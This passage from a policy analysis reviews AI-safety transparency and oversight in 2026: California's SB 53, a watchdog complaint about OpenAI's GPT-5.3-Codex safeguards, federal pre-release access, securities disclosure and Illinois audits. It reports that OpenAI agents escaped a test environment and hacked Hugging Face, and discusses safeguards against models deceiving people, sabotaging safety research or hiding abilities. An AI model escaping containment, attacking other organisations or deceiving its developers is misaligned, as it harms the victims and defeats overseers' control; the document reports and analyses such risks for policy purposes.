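There is a reasonable case for leaving the contents open. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that named a virology test in 2025 would already be out of date. But a law could have required companies to state how many questions a test had, which version of the model was tested and what score would have been worrying, since those requirements would still apply to newer tests.

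### The first complaint

A watchdog group filed a complaint under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity risk. The group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It read the framework as requiring special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

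OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said in the safety report that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its staff's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

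The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) doesn't help the company's case, since it describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". But a model that works for hours while a user steers it can't necessarily work without the user.

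The case depends on what the framework required, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow the framework. If the Midas Project's reading is right, an honest misunderstanding would not be an obvious defence, though it might reduce the penalty.

California's Attorney General had the power to settle the question. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was looking into the complaint, had rejected it or had never opened a case. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An office without such people would struggle to judge whether a model has long-range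 autonomy.

The complaint shows that SB 53 is of some use to outsiders. They could compare a public framework with a public safety report and find an apparent contradiction, but they couldn't establish from those documents whether the model had the disputed ability.

### An incident the law didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California decided that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

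The definitions help explain how that could happen, because a serious break-in at another company can fall outside all of them. An incident involving stolen model weights or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

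Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The public will learn little even about incidents that companies must report. Companies' reports to the state are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information once a year, starting in 2027.

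### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California could make the approach in its title work. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims.

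As written, SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law doesn't provide for it to inspect a company, test a model or routinely see what a company has redacted. Companies must keep the unredacted text for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a lawsuit.

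Singer and colleagues identify three early choices for California: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. The level of detail in frameworks matters most for safety reports. If a framework commits a company to state its baselines and the scores that would change its conclusion, omitting them from the assessment could be a violation. Companies have little reason to make such commitments voluntarily, and SB 53 gives the state no general power to require them, though New York's office may be able to.

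The study also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. After finishing their work on it, one of its writers joined Anthropic and another joined the California office that receives the companies' reports.

### What the US government sees before release

The US government may know more about a new model than any state does. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the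 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Unlike a public report on launch day, this access comes early enough to change a release. But the results aren't public, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework itself. If a model comes out on schedule, readers can't tell whether the government found it safe, had concerns that the company dealt with, or hardly looked at it.

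### Disclosure to investors

Securities law led to an important safety disclosure in 2026. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic disclosed in a November 10 amendment to its filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Investors can sue over important false statements or omissions in such a filing, and their losses could far exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to disclose uncomfortable facts rather than offer reassurance. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company submits its assessment of risks from its internal models to the state confidentially.

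A securities filing is still a poor substitute for a safety report. It covers what matters to investors, who may care more about a lawsuit than about a danger to other people. Anthropic's amendment gave the conclusion and a short reason, but not the measurements. Private companies don't have to make these filings, and a division of a large company may be too small a part of the business for its test results to matter to shareholders.

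### Compulsory outside assessment

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company can still require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking.

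The audit covers compliance, not whether the model is safe. If a company promises only a short multiple-choice test in its framework, an auditor could confirm that the company ran it and would not have to add that the test was too easy. But an auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test or misreported the result, which readers of a public report usually can't do.

The company publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends one to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who has seen all the evidence.

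A bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Developers would still hire the auditors, so they could look for a lenient one among those with a license. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. That could affect the Illinois audits before anyone has learned much from them. Virginia has moved more slowly, telling its officials to study whether such a system would work.

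California lawmakers introduced two more ambitious bills on December 7, 2026. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to large developers, so companies couldn't choose their own. Developers would have to assess severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, and the Office of Emergency Services could order them to suspend a model's training, use or release. Bonta and Encode are among the sponsors of both bills.

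The other bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the figures. METR had planned to examine a similar question at Anthropic in 2026, but the company dropped that part of the study. SB 27 would not let companies opt out of having their figures checked.
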